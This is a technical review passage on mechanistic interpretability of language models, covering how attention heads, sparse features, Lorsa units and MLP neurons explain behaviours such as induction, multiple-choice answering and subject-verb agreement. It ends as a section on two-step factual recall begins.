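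In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads. They note that removing these heads badly impairs such completions, so the evidence for induction heads is causal as well as visual.

The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for this prompt shows only the strong direct edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that a reader can learn from this edge only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

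Two steps in building the graph leave attention unexplained. One is freezing the attention patterns. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.8. The graph treats 0.8 as a constant, so it assigns no credit to the features that made the weight so high, even if the weight would have been 0.1 without them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers implement this in code by detaching the attention patterns from the calculation, so that no gradient passes through them. The graph will probably miss a "last token was Aunt" feature on "Sally", because the feature has no path to the output if it matters only by affecting where a later head attends.

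The other step is summing over heads. An edge adds up every route between two features, including routes through several heads in succession, so three routes worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same edge of 1.0 as a single head worth 1.0. The graph therefore doesn't show the induction head separately. It doesn't show the previous token head either, because that head affects the output through the induction head's attention pattern.

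Kamath and colleagues, several of whom had developed the original method, write that for many prompts the missing information "renders attribution graphs useless". Researchers still accept the omission because it makes the edges linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention patterns in a graph for Gemma-3-4b-it. A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, lists attention routing as something the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave unexplained. Such graphs lack heads because of how researchers build them, so the absence is not evidence that heads play a minor role.

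### Attention scores as pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first, QK attribution, explains why a head attended to a token. Before the softmax, the score that determines how much position $q$ attends to position $k$ is

$$s_{qk} = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions. An SAE can rewrite each of them as a sum of features, a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

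$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \left(v_i^T\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending token with one at the attended token. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers can sort the pairs by size of contribution and read the feature labels of the largest.

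The list of feature pairs explains the attention score for one position, but the softmax makes the attention weight depend on the scores of other positions too. With two tokens, for example, a token that scores 5 gets a weight of 0.88 if the other scores 3, but 0.5 if the other also scores 5. A full explanation would therefore also have to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, but have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which build position into the attention calculation. Part of the score then comes from information that isn't in the residual stream, so no feature there can account for it.

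### Finding the heads behind an edge

The second part of the remedy is to work out which heads carried an edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph because the two features an edge connects may be many layers apart. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and a signal can pass through one of them or bypass the attention layer. With five layers between two features, there are $13^5$, or about 370,000, possible paths.

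Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features at every layer, so that no edge could run through more than one head in succession. They tried three methods. Two learned features for attention layers, one by imitating the layer and the other by training an SAE on its output, but both let errors build up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. They settled on the third, an SAE on the residual stream at each layer.

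An edge between features in adjacent layers then has an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the residual stream simply carries forward. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ at positions $p_s$ and $p_t$, the attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the OV circuit of head $h$. Each term is that head's *head loading*. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1.5 and two heads both have an OV value of 0.4, but one attends to the source with a weight of 0.8 and the other with a weight of 0.1. Their loadings are 0.96 and 0.12, so the first head carries 89% of the attention part. A researcher would start with that head and use QK attribution to see why it attended there.

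This gain makes MLPs harder to explain, because the route through an MLP block is linear with transcoders but not with residual-stream SAEs. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through MLPs may now be uninterpretable or may hold only for the prompt under study. Neither kind of graph cleanly explains both attention and MLPs, so a researcher's choice between them also influences which is easier to name.

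### What the heads looked for in "Aunt Sally"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues first asked why the model attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". A small set of heads carried the edges, and their feature pairs suggested two rules that work together: look for any name, and look for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second rule depends on a "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally".

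To test this, they selected the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads in the model, and changed the feature only where it entered these heads' QK circuits, without changing what the heads copied. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature guides attention, although they had to change many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, much as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

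Kamath and colleagues then asked how information about "Aunt" reaches the first "Sally". Again, one set of heads carried nearly all the strong edges, mostly from an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. These heads do the job of a previous token head, but the largest feature pairs match by meaning. A "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a "title preceding name" feature, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This may not be the whole rule, because in a text with several titles the heads would need to attend to the nearest one, and the effect of position was left for future work. The older name, "previous token head", could still describe something these heads do that this analysis can't detect.

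In a version with the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to produce "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". One feature pair matches "Mary" at the attending token with "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", which is the original induction mechanism from 2021. Another pair matches "name of aunt/uncle" at both tokens. "Mary" and "name of aunt/uncle" barely interact, so the two pairs are separate reasons for attending to "Sue". The heads also tend to attend to names in general. "Induction" is thus an accurate name for one of several rules these heads follow.

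*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in the same model that match tokens more loosely. One attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its main feature pair connects an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in literal induction, so only the matching rule differs. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". An attention pattern alone would not show what these matches have in common.

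Kamath and colleagues caution that they label heads by their role on the prompt under study and don't expect a head to play only that role on other text. Their feature labels come from a broader set of examples, but their head labels have the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' labels.

### Named letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model seemed able to identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters, and the researchers set out to explain how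 the larger model does this matching.

They averaged each component's direct effect on the correct answer letter's logit over 128 prompts. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP blocks together accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of all 45 components from one prompt into a run on another, most of the model's performance shifted to the first prompt's answer. They sorted the heads into four classes by their attention patterns, after multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head reads. They found a fifth class, the content gatherers, by tracing the circuit one step back.

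| Class | Where it attends from the last token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | the letter of the right answer | raises that letter's logit |
| Single letter | mostly one particular letter | usually can't find the right answer alone |
| Uniform | all the letters about equally | not specified |
| Amplification | the last few tokens | may strengthen an answer already present |
| Content gatherer | the text of the right answer | helps the correct letter heads find its letter |

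Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, so the search selected 0.6% of the heads and 16% of the blocks. Most of the selected blocks contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and little or even negatively for the others. The researchers called heads that attend mostly to one letter "single letter heads" but gave no comparable name to blocks that support one letter.

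Lieberum and colleagues did not name MLP components because their analysis stopped at whole blocks. They write that treating a block as one node hides which of its neurons are active and what each contributes. They recommend neurons, or groups of neurons, as the better unit and leave that analysis for future work. Their circuit does include a large set of MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, which write information at the letters for the correct letter heads to use.

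The name "correct letter head" also needed qualification. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on normal questions. These dimensions seemed to encode "Nth item in a list", which would let a head find the second option whatever its label. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They concluded that the heads use a somewhat general feature for list items and something specific to the usual letters.

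### From "B" to "correct answer"

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the original attribution graph, a direct edge led from "B" features on the token "B" to the output "B", or to "say B" features just before the output. Like the "Aunt Sally" graph, this graph did not show why the model had read from B rather than from A or C.

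A fairly small number of heads carried these edges. Judging by their feature pairs, these heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues describe the second pair as "correct answer" at the attended token and "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" at the attending one. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens for B. In further experiments, they both weakened it there and strengthened it on the tokens for A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

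The heads in Haiku seem to use a general query for correct answers, but Lieberum and colleagues found little sign of one in Chinchilla's correct letter heads. The useful information there was in a query that varied with the answer, such as one for the second item. The two models may work differently, or the studies may have examined different steps, since Chinchilla's content gatherers also attend to the right answer. Nobody has run both analyses on one model, so how much of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis is unknown.

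Feature pairs also leave open how the model knows that 1945 is correct. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the features further.

Luger and colleagues later examined one of these answer selection heads on ordinary text. None of the passages that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. In a sentiment task and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched different features but followed a similar pattern: it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and helped to repeat it. Their best guess is that the head has this one broad function, but they weren't fully convinced and had checked only a handful of examples. If they are right, answer selection is a special case of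 what the head does.

### When the difference lies in the heads

For another prompt, the explanation depended on the heads even more directly. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Just before the answer, the graphs for the two questions contained different features, "plausible properties of things" for yellow and "discordant statements" for red. Kamath and colleagues traced both back to features on "banana". The "banana" features differed somewhat between the two questions, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

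The edges ran through different heads, called concordance heads and discordance heads. A match between "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention score of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads, while a mismatch between "banana" and "red" did the reverse. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

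Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The heads seem to check directly whether the banana and the colour in the question go together. A sequence of MLP features would not have been a good substitute for these two head names, because the comparison takes place in the QK circuits.

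QK attribution is one of several ways to explain attention with smaller units. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* learns separate features for queries and keys, then uses a mask to keep only the feature pairs that matter. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the joint query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Its method needs only one run of the model and doesn't use patching or a substitute model.

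*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further until most attention connections have no effect. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Across ten graphs, for tasks including greater-than and the Mary and John task, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to reach 90%. This makes the heads behind an edge easier to list, but the list describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

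### Attention superposition

All of these analyses except those that learn new units treat the model's own heads as the parts that move information. But a head may not be the right size of unit. Luger and colleagues found one that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one. These behaviours seem unrelated. Several heads can also share one job.

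Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model packs many attention units into fewer heads, as it packs many concepts into fewer neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with five such units and two heads. After training, the two heads represented all five units in a regular geometric arrangement. This happened when each unit copied only a few kinds of information and tended not to happen otherwise, so the result shows that attention superposition is possible under certain conditions.

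In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether attention features are spread across heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained an auxiliary network whose features could each move information through a weighted mix of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. They took this as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads. They also found that one SAE for two attention layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which suggests that some units extend across layers.

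Jermyn and colleagues were less successful when they tried to learn features for the attention patterns themselves. The reconstructions were too inaccurate, but in almost every version about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables beginning with C or K. The researchers found this puzzling and suspected a problem with the design. Still, they had not specified in advance which behaviour to look for, so the result is some evidence that induction is prominent in the model and not only in the literature.

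### Learned attention units

He and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method, low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP block: it learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using many small units of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit is a tiny attention head that reads along one direction and writes along another. For unit $h$ at position $i$,

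$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \left(w_v^h \cdot x_j\right), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the unit's attention pattern, $w_v^h$ is the direction it reads, and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z$ contribute to the output. Because $z$ is a single number, researchers can collect the passages that activate a unit most strongly, as they do for neurons and sparse features. They can also see how much each earlier token contributed to the activation.

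| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Separate QK circuits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

The last column shows a compromise. He and colleagues wanted to give every unit its own small QK circuit, but performance fell when they reduced the circuit's size. They kept each circuit as large as in the original heads and shared it among a group of 64 or 128 units. All units in a group therefore follow the same rule for where to attend, though they can copy different things. About a quarter of the units corresponded to a mixture of several original heads.

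One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". At the current token, its QK circuit responds to features such as "this token is 'thank'". At earlier tokens, it responds to "this token is 'you' and the previous one was 'thank'", though the previous token can also be "with" or "do". The unit then reads "you" and activates a "say 'you'" feature. This is the induction mechanism described in 2021, with each part labeled. The original model splits it almost equally between two induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7. Other units perform induction for surnames, for abbreviations or in Italian.

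The researchers also found smaller versions of name mover, successor and copy suppression heads. This supports the older names, but not independently, because He and colleagues looked for such units using path patching on known tasks. Some units had less familiar roles, including a group of "thematic anchors" in Llama-3.1-8B that attends to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from all later tokens in a sentence.

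Other units in that model fetch the numbers in a sum. For 36 + 62, three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to final digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Researchers had already found the same sorts of heuristics in MLP neurons, so once the units are small enough, they can give similar names to parts of attention and MLPs.

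He and colleagues compared Lorsa units with sparse features of the attention output, the kind Kissane and colleagues had used, by having a language model write and test descriptions of both. In 24 comparisons between layers, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no clear difference in 15. Lorsa's advantage is that each unit comes with an attention pattern and a QK circuit. But most of the units were never active, and early attempts to find pairs in which one unit guides the other's attention failed. The 2021 account had found such a link between a previous token head and an induction head, which allowed it to explain induction as well as describe it.

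OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what the group calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, including a new version of a well-known graph about Dallas and Austin. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. The nodes in each graph include both MLP features from the transcoders, drawn as circles, and attention units from Lorsa, drawn as triangles. A researcher can label either kind by reading the passages that activate it.

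## Subject–verb agreement described by features and by neurons

In "The secretaries near the cars have", the verb is plural because "secretaries" is plural. If the subject is "secretary", the verb changes to "has", even though the nearest noun, "cars", is plural. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three steps: recognise the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and favour the matching verb form. MLPs can do the first and last steps, but carrying the number from one token to another requires an attention head.

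Researchers can therefore find something to describe in this task with any unit of analysis. In a 2024 study that Yao and colleagues cite, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that carries the subject's number in both English and Spanish. Other researchers have used agreement to compare sparse features with neurons.

### Circuits of sparse features

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for agreement from SAE features. Arora and colleagues, who reused their code and test sentences, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

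1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the noun the verb agrees with.
2. Score each feature with integrated gradients, using points between its activations on the two sentences.
3. Average the scores over many pairs and keep the features that score highest.
4. Mean-ablate all other features and measure the circuit's faithfulness.

The test sentences come in four kinds:

| Type | Sentence and verb | Changed sentence and verb |
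|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

According to Yao and colleagues, the circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B had fewer than 250 nodes. At five minutes per node, one person could examine such a circuit in about 21 hours. Marks and colleagues also automated the search for behaviours and found thousands of feature circuits for behaviours nobody had specified in advance.

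Comparisons of this kind had favoured features over neurons, but they used the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons.

### Measuring a neuron before the output matrix

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP block has 14,336 hidden activations and an output with 4,096 entries. An active neuron adds its whole output column to that output, so its effect can be spread over all 4,096 entries. If only one neuron mattered and its effect were spread evenly, a circuit of activations would need one node, while a circuit of 100 output entries would preserve only 100/4,096 of the effect, or about 2%.

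The difference was also large in the real model. Arora and colleagues selected nodes using 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. When they used integrated gradients for attribution in both cases, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They found a similar factor in Gemma 2 2B, where increasing the number of SAE features from about 16,000 to 65,000 had little effect on circuit size.

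Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because they have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. The distribution of the scores is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Scores for activations varied more, so a few high-scoring neurons could account for more of the behaviour.

Where researchers measure also affects which layers appear in a circuit. The highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model. A researcher who measured only outputs could therefore miss much of the earlier processing of the subject.

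### What relevance patching changes

Even when Arora and colleagues measured activations, integrated gradients still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for SAE features. They then switched to relevance patching, or RelP. For a neuron with activation $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on the changed one, the two scores are

$$\text{IG} = (v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right|_{v^{(i)}}, \qquad \text{RelP} = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

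Here $L$ is the logit difference and $v^{(i)}$ is a point between $v'$ and $v$. Arora and colleagues used ten points, so integrated gradients needed ten backward passes, while RelP needed one.

When calculating the gradient, the replacement model treats the normalisation factors, the attention patterns, and the ratio of output to input in each SiLU function as constants. This ratio can differ greatly from the ordinary slope. At an input of about −1.28, SiLU has an output of −0.28 but a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient gives no credit to the parts that produced the input. RelP uses the ratio, about 0.22, so these parts receive some credit.

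RelP also halves the gradient where a Llama neuron multiplies the results of two sets of input weights. Otherwise, multiplying the gradient by the input would count the effect twice. For example, if the two results are $2x$ and $3x$ and we ignore the SiLU function, the neuron's activation at $x = 1$ is 6, but its slope times the input is 12.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on average across the four kinds of sentence. The number of distinct neurons could be smaller, because a neuron counts separately at each token position where it matters.

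The experiments make it possible to separate the effect of the unit from that of the attribution method:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs to MLP activations | integrated gradients | circuits about 100 times smaller |
| SAE features to MLP activations | integrated gradients | somewhat larger circuits |
| Integrated gradients to RelP | MLP activations | near-perfect scores with about 200 neurons |
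| Integrated gradients to RelP | SAE features of MLP outputs | slight improvement |
| Integrated gradients to RelP | SAE features of the residual stream | no improvement |

Most of the gain for neurons came from measuring them in a different place, and RelP closed the remaining gap. Because RelP helped neurons more than features, the attribution method partly determined which unit looked better. The results show that neurons can match the SAE features in these tests, but not that neurons are better units in general.

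RelP's advantage may also depend on the model and the unit. On a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 in Llama 3.1. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their 50 most important neurons for subject–verb agreement.

Arora and colleagues also scored neurons on the original sentences without the changed versions, and MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits. This matters for studying behaviours in ordinary text, where researchers may not know which word to change.

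### The heads missing from the neuron circuit

Because RelP freezes attention patterns, a neuron at "secretaries" gets credit if a head copies the neuron's information to the end of the sentence, but not if the neuron only makes the head attend to "secretaries". Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons in the original model, where attention patterns can change. These tests can show that the selected neurons matter, but they can't find neurons that the scoring missed.

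The tests also left every attention head running, because only MLP neurons were nodes. At least one head has to carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence, but the circuit of 200 neurons doesn't include it. In their account of Mary and John, Wang and colleagues instead named only heads and left the MLP blocks running.

The connections between the neurons were also less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest edges between them, but still needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A diagram of that size is too large for a person to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

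### Eighteen neurons and a head in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues included both neurons and a head in their circuit for Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8 heads and 8,192 neurons each. They used sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", with 400 pairs for finding the circuit and 192 for testing it. The final circuit has 19 parts:

| Parts | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 10 amplifier neurons, layers 1–12 | subject | respond to plural nouns |
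| Head 13.7 | last token before the verb | brings the subject's number to this position |
| 3 pro-agreement neurons, layer 14 | last token before the verb | favour the correct verb form |
| 5 anti-agreement neurons, layers 14–15 | last token before the verb | favour the wrong verb form |

Yao and colleagues tested the amplifier neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that aren't nouns. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. The other nine showed the same pattern. These neurons thus detect plurals, and they respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns.

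The pro- and anti-agreement neurons are the circuit's readout neurons, which turn the subject's number into a preference for a verb form. One neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and raises "are", "were" and "have" while lowering "is", "was" and "has". Another does the reverse after singular subjects. The anti-agreement neurons work against the right answer, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. Switching off all five anti-agreement neurons increased the model's preference for the correct verb by 24.7%.

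The researchers measured the preference for the correct verb as the difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect forms. The difference was 3.48 on the test sentences, which makes the correct form about 32 times as probable. Replacing the activations of all 19 parts with their averages reduced the difference to 0.76, a drop of 78%.

They also copied the activations of these parts from the sentence with the opposite subject number. This changed the preference from 3.48 to −2.29, so the model now favoured the verb for the other subject. Changing the subject itself gives −3.48, so the circuit produced 83% of the full change:

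$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 0.83$$

Copying everything in the layers and positions under study, which included about 6,000 times as many neurons, produced 88%. When the researchers instead replaced only the MLP activations outside the circuit in those layers and positions, the model's preference barely changed.

Head 13.7 produced 68% of the change by itself. Yao and colleagues trained a method to find the direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output that best controls the verb. Copying only that direction produced about 71%, and copying the other 255 had almost no effect. The head may do other things in other texts, but a single number nearly describes its contribution to agreement.

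The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it produced 82% of the change. It produced only 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the readout neurons work mainly just after a noun phrase, which would make "agreement neurons" too broad a name for them.

The researchers say that selecting the parts involved several judgement calls. They started with neurons that RelP ranked highly, added by hand a few that another method had identified, and removed three of the resulting 21 because these made little difference. They don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or most effective one possible. It omits a weaker head, 15.2, and neurons at the preposition that also carry information about number.

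It also omits the first MLP block. Switching this block off at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb, and Yao and colleagues think the block may create the representation of number that the circuit carries forward. If so, the circuit leaves out the component that performs the first step of the task. Tests of named heads in GPT-2 small also relied on an unnamed first MLP block.

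The finished model uses a small number of neurons, but the task does not require so few. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. At that point, Yao and colleagues needed an estimated 555 neurons at the subject to account for at least half of the behaviour by both of their tests. At the end of training, they needed 31. The most important head also changed during training, from head 15.7 to head 13.7, although performance stayed high.

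### Groups of neurons found without choosing a task

Both of these neuron studies started with a chosen behaviour. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B without choosing a behaviour first, and some of the neuron groups they found are involved in agreement.

One group has nine neurons in nine layers and helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". The model normally continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "are", but without this group it predicts "is". Another group of nine neurons, in layers 0 to 6, detects the plural ending "-s". When the researchers removed this group, the model treated the preceding word as if it were singular. This resembles the role of the amplifier neurons in Pythia-1B, although the two studies used different models and methods.

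Shilov and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, so their search could not recover the whole process behind "The secretaries near the cars have". They would have examined "cars" and missed any neuron that matters only at "secretaries".

The group for choosing words after "an" has particularly strong evidence for its label. It passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an". They also checked the reverse on 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing six of the group's neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six, plus four neurons that influence many prompts, and removing all the others in the same layers gave 0.053.

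Within this group, however, the neurons don't have clearly separate functions. On 100 prompts, one neuron in layer 14 preserved most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing only that neuron hardly changed the prediction because the others compensated. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A label for the whole group describes the behaviour well, but naming each neuron separately could suggest distinct functions that don't exist.

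A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups into types by reading prompts and the studied model's predictions before and after each group was removed. It placed 42.3% under common phrases, 19.5% under suppressing particular words and 2.9% under grammar. The grammar groups were few but widely used, accounting for 15.3% of the prompts explained by any of these groups. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

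Some groups also passed the tests without being meaningful units. In an experiment with one million prompts, the groups explained part of the prediction on 9.94% of test prompts. After the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, the shuffled groups still did so on 2.91%. Passing the tests on a few prompts therefore isn't enough to establish that a group has a single function.

### How clear the neurons' meanings are

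A circuit can be small even if nobody can describe its parts, so Arora and colleagues looked at what other text activates the neurons for "The secretaries near the cars have". Each neuron had two automatically generated descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, because neurons in Llama can be strongly active in either direction. For each description, a language model wrote 20 candidates, and a program chose the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

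Many of these descriptions have no obvious connection with agreement. For the top-scoring neuron at the subject, the description of positive activations is about the token "podem", a plural verb form in Portuguese, and the description of negative activations is vaguely about objects or concepts. When Arora and colleagues read the passages themselves, they found that the neuron activated negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations were less consistent and seemed to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

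Another neuron at the subject has a positive description about production processes in the chemical industry. Its negative description lists French verb forms, including "pourrait", "pourra" and "va", which are all third-person singular. In both cases the automatic description records particular words but omits the grammatical property they share. An unhelpful description is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has no clear meaning.

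The researchers' own interpretations were more informative, but they report them for only five of the circuit's 500 neurons. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another is active before forms of "be". A third activates in one direction at the ends of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and in the opposite direction on plural words in other languages. These examples support the idea that important neurons can have recognisable grammatical roles, but they don't show how many of the remaining 495 do.

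The evidence for the label "plural detector" is stronger in Pythia-1B, because Yao and colleagues compared the neurons' activations on hundreds of nouns and also tested how changing the neurons affected the verb. But they measured the activations on single words after "The", so a neuron could separate singular from plural nouns perfectly in this test and still respond to something unrelated in a longer text.

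There is evidence that neurons often respond to more than one concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, listed the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 with the highest activations on positive film reviews and did the same for negative reviews. More than 60% of the selected neurons appeared in both lists. This is a loose test, because a neuron that is strongly active on all kinds of text would appear in both lists without distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones. The study's "neurons" are also entries of a layer's hidden state, which, like MLP outputs, are a different unit from the hidden activations in Arora and colleagues' circuits.

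Haider and colleagues also found that different concepts often produced different ranges of activation in the same neuron. In Llama-3.2-3B, one neuron had moderate activations on science and technology news and higher ones on technology stories with a business angle. Changing a neuron only within the range for one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching it off completely. If MLP neurons behave similarly, researchers who read only the passages with the strongest activations will miss some of the neurons' meanings.

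More recent work gives more reason for optimism about describing neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by Tigges and colleagues, in which short descriptions of neurons could predict their strong activations. They also cite Cammarata's proposal that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are generalising across related patterns. The neuron that responds to English plural subjects and Portuguese plural verbs might be an example, since a reader who doesn't know Portuguese would see two unrelated sets of words.

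## Two-step factual recall and the grouping of features into named concepts

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". Unlike the answers in the sentences about Mary and Aunt Sally, "Austin" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it and has to rely on what it learned in training. It may recall the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may have learned a direct association between the two cities.

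Researchers have looked for the intermediate step, "Texas", with cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features, ordinary transcoder features and neurons. All of these units yield more parts than fit in a readable diagram, so researchers merge similar parts and name the groups.

### Factual recall before features

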